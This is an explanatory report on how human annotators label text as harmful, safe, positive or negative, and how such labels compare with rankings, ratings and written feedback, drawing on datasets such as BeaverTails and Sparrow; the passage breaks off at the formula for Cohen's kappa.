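# Categorical and binary human labels for harmful, positive and negative text, and how they compare with rankings and written feedback

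## What is a categorical label, and how does it differ from other human feedback?

A categorical label assigns a piece of text to one class from a fixed set, such as harmful or safe, or positive, neutral or negative. Researchers and companies collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to estimate how much abuse a website carries, to train programs that sort text automatically, and to judge or improve the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one word after another. Other kinds of human feedback include picking the better of two texts, scoring a text on a scale, and writing down what is wrong with it.

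An annotator is a person who labels, rates, compares or comments on text at someone's request, normally following written guidelines that explain what each class covers. An item is the piece of text an annotator judges, such as a tweet, a film review, or a chatbot's answer together with the question. Several annotators usually judge the same item, and the researchers then choose one label to treat as correct, called the gold label, often by majority vote. An item can be as small as a single word. For *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), which studied how to explain why a program flags a comment as abusive, 40 undergraduates highlighted the parts of Wikipedia comments that they considered personal attacks. About four students read each comment, and their majority vote on each word became its gold label.

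The term "gold label" can make a majority vote sound more authoritative than it is. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon point out in *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, that a comment six out of ten annotators call an attack gets the same majority label as one that all ten call an attack, though the two comments are probably different in nature.

Human judgements of text are mostly used as training data. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled items to assign classes to new ones. A reward model gives each output a number instead of a class. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), it stands in for human feedback by scoring desirable outputs higher than undesirable ones, and developers use the scores to train a language model without asking annotators to judge every new output.

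### Kinds of label set

A binary label has two possible values. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to know whether a Wikipedia comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Their form had five boxes, to distinguish attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party, quotations of someone else's attack, and other kinds of attack, but they used only whether there was an attack. Many binary labels are made this way, by merging the answers to a more detailed question.

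In a multi-class label set, the annotator picks exactly one of three or more classes. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language that is not hate speech, and neither. They gave offensive language its own class because many earlier studies had lumped it together with hate speech. An annotator who can choose only "hateful" or "fine" has no good label for a tweet that quotes a profane rap lyric.

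Multi-label datasets allow several classes to apply to the same text. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of questions with answers from a language model, annotators checked every question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm. Pairs that fell under "discrimination" often fell under "hate speech" as well (a correlation of 0.41). "Violence" also tended to appear with "non-violent unethical behavior", since the violence category includes incitement and written instructions for crimes. A pair counts as safe only if the annotators find no risk in any of the 14 categories, so "unsafe" covers 16,383 of the 16,384 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers.

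Classes can also have an order. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor dataset, added three levels of severity to the unsafe pairs. Minor harm is short-lived, and an individual can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professional or government intervention, while severe harm typically affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. An ordered label set is close to a rating, which is a judgement of one output on a graded scale such as 1 to 7. In practice, they differ in that each severity level has a written description, whereas an annotator who hesitates between a 4 and a 5 often has little guidance beyond a feeling for the scale. The boundary is still unclear, and Chaudhari and colleagues classify "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct" as ratings.

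### Feedback as a function

The neatest way to line up all these kinds of judgement comes from Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback on machine-written text. They treat feedback as a function h that takes an input x and one or more outputs y₁, …, yₙ and returns some feedback f from a set F:

h : X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F

The kinds of feedback then differ only in how many outputs go in and which set F the result comes from.

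- A binary label takes one output, and F is {0, 1}. With k exclusive classes F is {1, …, k}, and with k classes that may overlap it is every string of k zeros and ones.
- A rating also takes one output and returns a number.
- A comparison takes two outputs and returns the better one. A ranking takes n outputs and returns one of their n! possible orders. Four outputs have 24 orders, and a full ranking of the four settles six comparisons.
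- Written feedback takes an output and returns text: a comment, a correction or a rewritten answer.

The input can be empty, which is how a tweet or a film review fits the scheme.

The main division in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is between feedback on how several outputs relate, which includes comparisons and rankings, and feedback on the properties of a single output, which includes labels, ratings and written comments. By this division, a "harmful" label is more like a paragraph of criticism than a choice between two answers. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) instead divides feedback into orderings, absolute assessments (which include both labels and scores) and language.

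Labels can be collected from data with only one text per occasion, such as an archive of one person's emails or reviews, whereas a comparison requires two outputs for the same input. For this reason, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used single-output judgements to adapt a model to individual users in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*.

Fernandes and colleagues expect simple formats to be easier to collect and to use in training, but to carry less information. They also acknowledge that their function simplifies the real world, because it returns one value per item, while different people may give contradictory feedback on the same text. This simplification is much harder to defend when people judge whether a joke is harmful than when they judge whether a reviewer liked a toaster.

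### One prompt, two answers

An invented case makes the differences concrete. A user writes to a chatbot: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" Answer A recommends hiding a sleeping tablet in a piece of sausage and throwing it over the fence. Answer B recommends spraying the dog with a garden hose whenever it barks. One annotator might respond like this:

| Kind of feedback | Question | Answer A | Answer B |
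|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Is the answer harmful? | harmful | harmful |
| Multi-class label | Dangerous, unkind or acceptable? | dangerous | unkind |
| Multi-label | Cruelty to animals? Misuse of medicines? Threats to people? | cruelty, misuse of medicines | cruelty |
| Ordered label | No harm, minor, moderate or severe? | moderate | minor |
| Rating | How helpful is it, from 1 to 7? | 4 | 2 |
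| Comparison | Which answer is less harmful? | worse | better |
| Comparison | Which answer is more helpful? | better | worse |
| Written feedback | What should change? | "This could kill a small dog. Suggest talking to the neighbour first." | "Cruel, and useless once the user is asleep." |

The binary labels are the same for both answers, so they don't show that A is worse, but the comparison on harm does. If B instead gave sensible advice, such as talking to the neighbour, keeping a diary of the noise and ringing the council if nothing changes, its binary label would change from harmful to not harmful. The comparison would still rate B as less harmful than A, so nobody could tell from the comparison alone whether B was fit to show to a user.

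A known weakness of comparisons is that annotators mostly have no way to answer that neither output is good. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) observe this in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of 95 papers, and suspect that the problem is most serious when the question is about harm. One remedy is to collect labels as well. In BeaverTails, annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to the same question for harmlessness, and had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

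The two comparisons in the table give opposite results, and this is not peculiar to the dog example. Ji and colleagues describe a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A precise step-by-step recipe would be very helpful but extremely harmful, so they collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Any kind of feedback, including labels, depends on the question the annotator had in mind.

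Only the written comments include a reason. Chaudhari and colleagues imagine that a model writes a funny story about two named people in a certain profession, and an annotator labels it inappropriate. The label alone doesn't show whether the annotator objected to the humour, the profession or the use of real people.

### Two meanings of "binary feedback"

Ma and colleagues use the confusing term "binary feedback" for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output, as opposed to a choice between two outputs. In their own experiments, they counted a user's past writing as approved and other people's writing as disapproved, correcting for what the two have in common, rather than collecting actual ratings. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026) likewise uses "binary feedback" for one bit about one expert's performance on a task, and "pairwise feedback" for a record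 of which of two experts did better.

In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) use "binary feedback" to mean a comparison in which a person states which of two items is better, without stating by how much. They find that, within a broad family of statistical models, dropping the strength of each preference can bring the estimated ranking closer to the true one when enough people contribute comparisons. The paper's subtitle states that binary feedback can outperform ordinal comparisons, but this result has no bearing on whether to ask people for harmful-or-safe labels. Some works use "binary" for both comparisons and labels. In *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a "binary preference" is a choice between two outputs, but "binary" feedback is also a mark of desirable or undesirable on one output.

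Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that choices between two outputs have become so widespread that people often treat "learning from human feedback" as a synonym for learning from such choices. This explains why binary labels get confused with comparisons. In the rest of this report, a binary label is a two-valued judgement of one item, and a comparison is a choice between two outputs.

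### From film reviews to model outputs

Sorting text by opinion rather than by topic took shape in 2002, when two papers with almost the same title appeared independently. Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, took 410 reviews of cars, banks, films and holiday destinations from the website Epinions and tried to predict whether each one recommended its subject. The program needed no labelled examples for training. It picked out two-word phrases with an adjective or adverb in them and used the search engine AltaVista to count how often each phrase occurred near the word "excellent" and near the word "poor". From the counts it computed a score,

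score = log₂ [ hits(phrase near "excellent") × hits("poor") / ( hits(phrase near "poor") × hits("excellent") ) ],

which is positive when the phrase keeps better company than chance would predict. If the average over a review's phrases was positive, the program classed the review as a recommendation. It was right 74% of the time, against 59% for always guessing "recommended". Films were the hardest, at 66%, partly because an admiring review of a good thriller is full of unpleasant words.

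In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan instead trained classifiers on labelled film reviews. They converted the reviewers' star ratings into positive, negative and neutral labels, dropped the neutral reviews, and ran three standard learning methods on 700 positive and 700 negative ones. The best classifier was 82.9% accurate, while word lists that two graduate students wrote by intuition were 58% and 64% accurate. Sentiment was still harder to classify than topic, for which the same methods had reached 90% or more. One reason is that a sentence can be negative without containing an obviously negative word, as in the paper's example, "How could anyone sit through this movie?"

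In both studies the gold labels came free from the people who wrote the reviews. A reviewer is the authority on whether they liked the film, so the researchers needed no annotators and had no disagreements to resolve. But people who insult others online seldom label their own comments as insults, and whether a comment is abusive depends on how it strikes someone else. The abuse datasets of the 2010s therefore relied on paid readers, along with guidelines, screening tests and majority votes.

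Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten crowdworkers judge whether each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. Only 0.9% of comments in a random sample did, too few to train a classifier well, so the researchers added comments that users had posted around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Of those, 16.9% contained attacks. The researchers trained a classifier and ran it over all 63 million comments in the archive. Its judgements were about as good as the pooled judgement of three crowdworkers. It worked better when they trained it on the share of annotators who saw an attack than on the majority label, even for predicting the majority label.

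Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and three or more workers labeled each tweet. After the researchers dropped the tweets without a majority label, 24,802 remained. A majority of workers labeled only 5% of these as hate speech, and all of them did so for just 1.3%. They labeled most of the rest as offensive but not hate speech. The classifier the researchers trained did well overall but misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech, usually as something milder.

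All these annotators and reviewers dealt with text that people had already written for their own purposes. The review by Kirk and colleagues shows that researchers were slow to adopt human judgement of machine-written text. Twenty-two of the papers it covers date from 2014 to 2019 and describe training older kinds of language system, largely for translation and dialogue. Few of the 22 used direct human feedback. In two, people answered a series of yes-or-no questions, and another reduced the outcome to a success-or-failure reward. Because human judgement was slow and expensive, other researchers used substitutes, such as the mood or length of a conversation partner's replies, or the similarity between an output and an existing human translation. None of the 22 aimed at values such as harmlessness. In another 50 papers, which worked with large language models, people judged the outputs, often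 through comparisons but also through yes-or-no questions, ratings, comments and edits.

The change altered what annotators label. A tweet can be labelled on its own, but a chatbot's answer may be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had a small language model answer provocative questions and asked annotators to label each question and answer together. If the answer defuses a harmful question, the pair counts as safe. The larger release covers 16,851 questions and 99,734 distinct pairs, averaging 3.34 annotations per pair. Model-written text also made comparisons easier to collect. A person rarely reviews the same film twice, but the PKU-SafeRLHF team had its models write ten extra answers to each prompt and kept the good ones that differed most from one another.

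## How is a labelling task for model outputs set up?

A chatbot's answer can be cheerful, insulting, prejudiced or dangerous, or several of these at once, so whoever sets up a labelling task must first choose which properties the annotators should judge. They then decide how much of the conversation to show, which classes to offer and how to define them, where to find the items, how many people should judge each one, and whose judgement counts when annotators disagree. Teams have made these choices differently, so "unsafe" can mean different things in different datasets.

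### Tone, regard, toxicity and harm

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, or the opinion it expresses. Tone and opinion are nearly the same in a film review, but they can differ in text about people. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), a paper on bias in machine-written text, uses the term "regard" for the attitude a text conveys towards a person or group. "She was thrilled to get away with shoplifting again" is cheerful but conveys low regard for its subject. "The surgeon wept after losing the child she had fought all night to save" is sad but conveys high regard. A researcher who used sentiment labels to test whether a model writes less respectfully about women than about men would wrongly count the first sentence as respectful and the second as disrespectful.

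Whether a text is toxic depends on how readers react to it. Perspective API, a Google service for screening online comments, treats a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition appears in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier.

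Harmfulness depends on what a text might lead to. Suppose a user with diabetes asks a chatbot whether they can skip their insulin on days when they feel well. The reply "Of course, and how lovely that you're feeling better!" is polite but could put the user in hospital. Someone labelling for toxicity would pass that reply and flag "Don't be an idiot. Ring your doctor before you touch the dose", which is rude but harmless and gives good advice.

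Ji and colleagues, who made the BeaverTails dataset, ran into this problem when they gave 140 malicious prompts to four language models and scored the results with Perspective API. It gave low scores to many answers about terrorism, drugs and animal abuse that human annotators, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the team's own classifier had all labelled harmful. It also flagged harmless answers to sexual questions. The comparison is a little unfair because Google designed Perspective API for comments, and here it received each question and answer as one block of text, so a crude question could raise the score of a sensible answer. The test also had only ten prompts per type of harm. But a tool designed to detect rudeness would be expected to miss dangerous answers that are calmly worded.

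People also disagree about what counts as harmful, and whoever writes the guidelines decides. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, annotators ignore factual errors unless they concern safety, law or morality, so a completely wrong account of what happened on January 6th counts as safe, but a reassuring answer about eating 4,000 mg of salt counts as unsafe. The guidelines also put encouragement to join demonstrations under violence and incitement, and count strong opinions on controversial political topics as unsafe. OpenAI's class for depictions of illegal sexual activity mostly follows United States law. A "harmful" label therefore means that the text breaks a particular policy, and many readers would reject parts of any such policy.

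### How much of the conversation to show

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, showed annotators only the user's prompt. Each annotator wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and then labelled the prompt for harm. Labelling the prompt alone suits a guard model, a classifier that checks text going into or coming out of a language model, when it has to act before there is an answer. In one prompt, the user addresses the chatbot as "Raven", a sharpshooter in a dystopia, and eventually asks for tips on aiming in a video game. The annotator labelled it completely safe. A request for an insult for someone with a hairy back was labelled "completely harmful".

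In BeaverTails, annotators judged the question and answer together, so the hairy-back question and its answer would have been labelled safe if the chatbot had talked the user out of it. The answer "I agree!" is harmless after most questions, but the guidelines class it as unsafe after an antisemitic remark because it offers no rebuttal. Neither dataset's labels can replace the other's, because a prompt label describes the user's request and a pair label describes how the model dealt with it.

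Some faults only emerge over several turns. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind that had to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Other rules forbade it to claim a human life history or build a relationship with the user. An annotator talked with Sparrow and then judged whether it had broken one particular rule at any point in the conversation. Because the label applies to the whole conversation, it doesn't show which message was at fault.

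### Which classes to offer

Sentiment researchers learned early that sentences in the middle of the scale are hard to classify. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a widely used collection of sentences from film reviews, comes in a five-way and a two-way version. The five-way version has these classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. The two-way version merges the stronger and weaker classes on each side and leaves out the neutral sentences. A classifier trained on the two-way version has to label a neutral sentence such as "The film opens in Lisbon" positive or negative. Its accuracy will also look higher than a five-way classifier's, partly because it has fewer classes to choose from and partly because the sentences that are hardest to classify have been removed.

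If there is a neutral class but no separate "mixed" class, an annotator will probably use neutral both for text with no opinion, such as "The film opens in Lisbon", and for text with conflicting opinions, such as "The acting is superb and the plot is idiotic". A film studio reading the results couldn't tell whether reviewers were indifferent or had conflicting opinions.

Designers of safety labels must also decide how to handle borderline items. Glaese and colleagues gave annotators five options: definitely break, probably break, unsure, probably follow and definitely follow. They then merged the definite and probable options into "break" and "follow" and discarded the "unsure" judgements. Ferrao and colleagues offered four options, from completely safe to completely harmful, with no middle option, so annotators had to lean one way. The researchers then reduced the answers to two classes.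 Discarding unsure judgements makes the remaining labels cleaner, but a violation rate computed from them leaves out the conversations people found hard. Forcing a choice keeps those conversations in, but some of the labels are little better than guesses.

A labelling task can also include classes for answers that are neither good nor dangerous. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) sorted 60,000 outputs from ten models in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous classes. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. About 50.5% of outputs were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. With only safe and unsafe classes, most refusals would presumably have counted as safe, and a model that refused every prompt would have had a perfect safety score.

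OpenAI's taxonomy of 2022 used subclasses to mark severity. It had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Hateful content, for example, divided into four subclasses:

- threats or calls for violence against a group
- derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements
- neutral mentions of a group's identity
- hate speech in context, such as a quotation that the writer goes on to criticise

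OpenAI treated only the top two as undesired. The acceptable subclasses give annotators a place for text that uses the vocabulary of hate speech without the malice. Markov and colleagues report that subclasses can greatly reduce disagreement. The resulting classifier made eight predictions, one for each main category and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

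A classifier cannot detect kinds of harm that its taxonomy leaves out. The taxonomy behind OpenAI's moderation service had no category for terrorism, privacy violations, or drugs and weapons. When Ji and colleagues tested the service on their 140 prompts, it found no harm in the two weakest models' answers on these subjects, although all three other judges rated at least half of those answers harmful.

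### One broad question or many narrow ones

An alternative to a long list of classes is to ask annotators only whether an answer is harmful. Ji and colleagues tried this for the first two weeks of BeaverTails. Annotators gave each question and answer an overall safety verdict and ranked the answers in the same sitting. The annotators and researchers disagreed so often about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question that a large part of the rankings was unusable. The most serious disagreements were over whether a factually wrong answer is harmful because it is wrong, and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control.

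The team then split the work into two stages, with the yes-or-no questions about the 14 harm categories first and the rankings second. Agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%, but the new procedure may not account for all of the increase, because the team was also training the annotators and answering their questions almost daily.

Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had two annotators judge each one against every specific harm rule and also against a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful." They then merged the specific judgements into a single judgement of whether the chatbot broke any of the harm rules. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.53 for the merged judgement and 0.37 for the general rule, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both figures cover the same conversations, so the difference must come from the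 question annotators were asked.

Narrow rules miss some harms, however. Of 566 conversations in which people had tried to make the chatbot break the general rule, at least 19 contained a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered, such as an unforeseen type of misinformation. A catch-all question is therefore worth keeping, even if its answers are less consistent.

### Writing the guidelines

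Annotators need borderline examples to understand what a class covers. The BeaverTails guidelines explain that slang isn't necessarily foul language and that pest control isn't animal abuse. They allow a chatbot to say how many children Bill Gates has, but it must refuse to give private details about a user's relative, because it doesn't know who the user's relatives are. They also give "It's illegal, but please drive slowly when you do" as an example of an unsafe answer to the question of whether drink-driving is illegal.

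Sparrow's rules had to be much shorter because annotators were given a different rule in each conversation. Glaese and colleagues therefore wrote each rule so that a person could understand it without reading the other 22. To make up for the brevity, they had each annotator practise on five to ten tasks and then showed them the right answers with explanations. They used rule judgements only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

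Guidelines usually need revision once annotators apply them to real items. Ferrao and colleagues had all six annotators label the same 30 prompts before settling the final wording. Markov and colleagues met regularly to review cases where outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed, then added examples and sharper definitions. For BeaverTails, a contractor selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates using a test that required at least 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. Even so, the researchers rejected every batch of labels for two weeks. Agreement between the annotators and the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months.

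That figure measures how well the annotators learned the researchers' standard, which could be wrong or too narrow in outlook. Some projects want annotators' own opinions, so they deliberately leave the definitions loose.

### Three revisions of one guideline

Borderline answers can lead a team to revise its labelling guideline. For example, a hypothetical team that wants to find chatbot answers that give bad medical advice begins with one sentence: "Answer yes if the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice."

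A user asks what happens if someone takes too much paracetamol. The chatbot replies that an overdose can destroy the liver, that the person may feel fairly well for the first day, and that they should go to hospital at once. One annotator labels the reply harmful because overdoses are dangerous. The team then adds a sentence to the labelling instructions: "Judge what would happen if the user acted on the answer, and ignore how alarming the subject is."

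Another user takes tablets for epilepsy and has had no seizures for a year. The chatbot replies that it's fine to stop the tablets today, and adds, "I'm not a doctor, so do check with yours." Stopping suddenly can bring the seizures back. Two annotators answer yes, but a third thinks the warning makes the reply responsible. The team adds a rule: "A warning makes dangerous advice acceptable only if it tells the user to see a professional before acting."

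A third user takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and wants to know what else might help. The chatbot suggests porridge and a large glass of grapefruit juice every morning. All three annotators say the answer isn't dangerous. They are wrong, since grapefruit juice can raise the amount of simvastatin in the blood enough to damage muscle. The annotators didn't know this, so no definition of "dangerous" would have helped. Because they all agreed, their labels gave no sign of the mistake. This time the team changes the procedure: "If the answer recommends anything to a user who takes a medicine, look up the combination in the drug reference. If you can't find it, choose 'can't tell', and a pharmacist will decide."

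The guideline is now several times its original length, has a third class, and requires a pharmacist. It still doesn't specify how likely or how serious the damage must be, and the team will eventually find an answer it can't label without deciding this.

Glaese and colleagues avoided most of this work by banning medical advice. With an in-house legal expert, they wrote a rule for Sparrow: "do not offer medical advice; instead suggest asking a doctor". Sparrow could still discuss general questions about biology and medicine. An annotator can apply this rule to the grapefruit answer without knowing any pharmacology. But sound advice to rest a sprained ankle also breaks the rule, so a label saying the rule was broken doesn't show that the answer was dangerous.

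### Where the items come from

A team that labels a random sample of outputs will find very little harm, because most people use chatbots for ordinary purposes and developers train their models to avoid harmful answers. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At the lower rate, annotators would find about two hateful threats in 10,000 random prompts.

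OpenAI's solution was active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next. The procedure ran in a loop:

1. Draw a large random sample of real traffic and mask personal information.
2. Score every item with the latest classifier.
3. Choose items for labelling in three ways: some at random, some that the classifier scores as likely to be undesired, and some that it is least sure about, with scores near 0.5.
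4. Have annotators label them, retrain the classifier and start again.

To measure the benefit of active learning, Markov and colleagues ran the same process twice, once with active learning and once with random sampling. Each run started from 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 items and sent about 2,000 to annotators.

| Share of the chosen items | Random sampling | Active learning |
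|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Nothing undesired | 96.57% | 59.54% |

In a batch of 2,000, these rates give about 13 hateful threats with active learning and fewer than one with random sampling. The classifier improved more in every category when it was trained on the samples chosen by active learning.

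Labels from the guided sample don't show how common harm is. In that sample, 40% of the text was undesirable, compared with about 3.4% of ordinary traffic. The random portion of each batch still reflects the base rate, the share of items that really belong to a class. It is also the only portion that can catch a type of harm the classifier confidently scores as safe, because the other two methods would never select such text.

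A classifier trained on a collection with many harmful items can also learn to flag harmless phrases that often appear in them. In one public dataset that OpenAI used, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful, and the classifier began to treat the phrase itself as hateful. An earlier version had confidently classed the phrase "black women", on its own, as hate. In response, the team created 69,000 sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", using both groups of people and objects, such as a black blanket, as subjects. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

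Ferrao and colleagues used a classifier to select only hard prompts for human labelling. They trained three copies on a tenth of an existing dataset of prompts, WildGuardMix, and had people label the remaining prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. The original dataset had marked 70.1% of these prompts as adversarial, meaning that they disguised what the user wanted or were meant to trick the model. The new annotators disagreed with the original safe-or-harmful label on 27.5% of the selected prompts. This rate doesn't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole, because the researchers deliberately picked the prompts on which mistakes were most likely.

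In adversarial sampling, people try to provoke the harm they want to label. Sparrow's annotators saw one rule and tried to make the chatbot break it. Glaese and colleagues found that having a specific target mattered. People who tried to provoke any kind of harm seldom thought of financial advice, for example, even though their instructions listed it. The team collected 14,576 conversations this way.

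Violation rates from such data measure how often a chatbot breaks rules when people are trying to make it do so. The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations, and would presumably break it much less often with users who just wanted an answer. Likewise, 55% of the question-and-answer pairs in BeaverTails are unsafe because the questions were provocative, so figures from that dataset don't show how often chatbots do harm in daily use.

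### How many people judge each item

A team with money for 10,000 judgements can label 10,000 items once or 1,000 items ten times. A classifier usually benefits from varied examples, so many teams label more items instead of collecting more labels per item. In the smaller release of BeaverTails, one annotator judged each pair. People who had tried to provoke Sparrow judged their own conversations, though other people also judged finished conversations in a separate task. Letting people judge their own conversations is cheap, but someone who has just spent several minutes trying to provoke a violation might be too ready to see one.

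For the benchmark *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, across 13 language settings. They had language models write prompts and responses that broke or respected these rules. To check the labels the items already had, five models judged every item against its rule, and the team kept an item only if at least four agreed. One of the five, GPT-5, had also written some of the safe responses.

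To see whether people would give the same labels, the researchers picked 20 items of each of four types in every language setting, 1,040 in all, and recruited ten native or primary speakers for each item. The annotators saw the item, the category of risk and the rule, and answered yes or no to whether the item broke the rule. Their instructions explained that a request for help with breaking into a house violates a rule against instructions for illegal activities, but a question about the legal consequences of doing so doesn't.

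On average, 81.6% of the individual judgements matched the dataset's labels. The figure was 88.1% for the simplest prompts and 82.8% both for more elaborately disguised prompts and for those with added text meant to fool a guard model. It was only 72.6% for responses, which Zhao and colleagues had deliberately made difficult. The unsafe responses avoid openly malicious wording, while the safe ones seem to go along with a harmful request and then steer towards something legitimate.

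Random guessing would match a two-class label half the time, so 72.6% is a modest result for a question with an explicit rule. The majority verdict of the ten annotators matched the label for 82.7% of the responses, with ties counted as failures, so individual errors evidently cancel out to some extent. The remaining 17% or so could be errors by the models or by the people, and the comparison doesn't show which. Before any person saw the items, the researchers discarded those on which the models disagreed, so the match would probably be lower on unfiltered text.

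### Whose judgement counts

When two annotators disree, there is no majority. In one of their experiments, Glaese and colleagues counted a rule as broken if either annotator said so. Suppose that each annotator misses 30% of real violations and wrongly reports a violation in 10% of conversations without one, and that their mistakes are independent. Accepting a report from either annotator then misses only 9% of violations (0.3 × 0.3) but wrongly flags 19% of conversations without one (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring both to report a violation would miss 51% and wrongly flag 1%. The right choice depends on which mistake is worse, and it can change the share of items labelled "harmful" severalfold even when the annotators' individual judgments stay the same.

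Other teams appoint an arbiter, such as the senior reviewer who settled conflicts in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's check of GPT-4o. For BeaverTails, the contractor's reviewers examined every pair, and the researchers then inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They didn't require full agreement, partly because it was unrealistic and might have imposed their own biases on the annotators. Ferrao and colleagues left conflicts unresolved and, where several people had labelled a prompt, kept each judgement as a separate training example.

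Checking the labels is harder when harm is rare. If one item in a thousand is harmful, an annotator who marks everything safe without reading it will agree with a careful auditor 99.9% of the time. For every category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten items that annotators had labelled undesired, to find false alarms, and ten that the classifier had given a probability above 50% of being undesired, to find misses. They also searched for mistakes by splitting the training data in two, training a classifier on each half and using it to check the labels in the other. They audited some of the labels that disagreed with the classifiers' predictions, and if more than 30% of those were wrong, annotators relabelled all the items with such disagreements.

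### What the work does to annotators

Every method that finds more harmful text also exposes people to more of it. To protect annotators working on Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues had an independent ethics committee review the study, let annotators skip any task or rule without losing pay, and limited how much data they would collect on sensitive subjects, raising the limits only if people reported no ill effects. After each task that might involve harmful language, annotators rated its effect on their well-being compared with similar tasks without such language.

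In 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%), people who had tried to provoke Sparrow reported a worse effect, compared with 13 of 209 (6.2%) for people who had read and judged finished conversations. One likely reason is that readers had to look at a conversation before they could skip it. One annotator pointed out that just being offered a disturbing subject could cause distress. Others felt bad about what they had typed to provoke the chatbot, and the team clarified in the instructions that nobody would take it for their real opinion.

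These percentages are surprisingly low, given that 62.3% of annotators in an earlier study of toxicity labelling by Welbl and colleagues said the work affected them worse than other labelling. Glaese and colleagues suspect that mixing harmful subjects with innocuous ones and letting people skip helped, but they didn't test this. A survey straight after a task also can't detect harm that builds up over months. The reassuring results from Sparrow may not apply to the 70 people who labelled BeaverTails, because they worked on it full time, eight hours a day, whereas Sparrow's annotators took on tasks through a crowdsourcing website. The BeaverTails annotators earned an estimated $7 to $9 an hour, at least about twice Beijing's minimum wage.

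Protecting labellers from harmful text can mean collecting less data on it. Sparrow's developers collected 4,302 judgements on whether it claimed to have feelings or opinions, but only 284 on sexual aggression. They believe the smaller datasets are one reason training did little to stop Sparrow from producing stereotypes and insults when people tried to elicit them.

Ferrao and colleagues had six university students annotate prompts as part of a course. Students who didn't want to read a prompt could mark it for removal without giving a reason, using the same button as for nonsensical or repeated prompts. The team discarded 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because of that button. The data don't show how many of the removed prompts were nonsensical and how many a student found too distressing to read.

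## How can one tell whether the labels are reliable?

A label is reliable if another annotator, following the same guidelines, would give the same one. To test this, researchers have two or more people label the same items and measure how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can mislead when one class is rare, as harmful text usually is, so statisticians devised measures that correct for agreement by chance.

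The test works only if annotators don't confer. According to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), the content analysis specialist Klaus Krippendorff requires at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work separately from instructions fixed in advance. People who discuss hard items first will agree more often, but a new group might not reach the same labels from the written guidelines alone. The BeaverTails researchers coached their annotators almost daily, so by this standard the annotators' rising agreement is weak evidence about the guidelines.

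### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Two people who choose between "harmful" and "safe" by tossing coins will agree on about half the items. If both ignore the text and each label a random 5% of items harmful, they will agree on about 90.5%, because both will say "safe" 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and "harmful" 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

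Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

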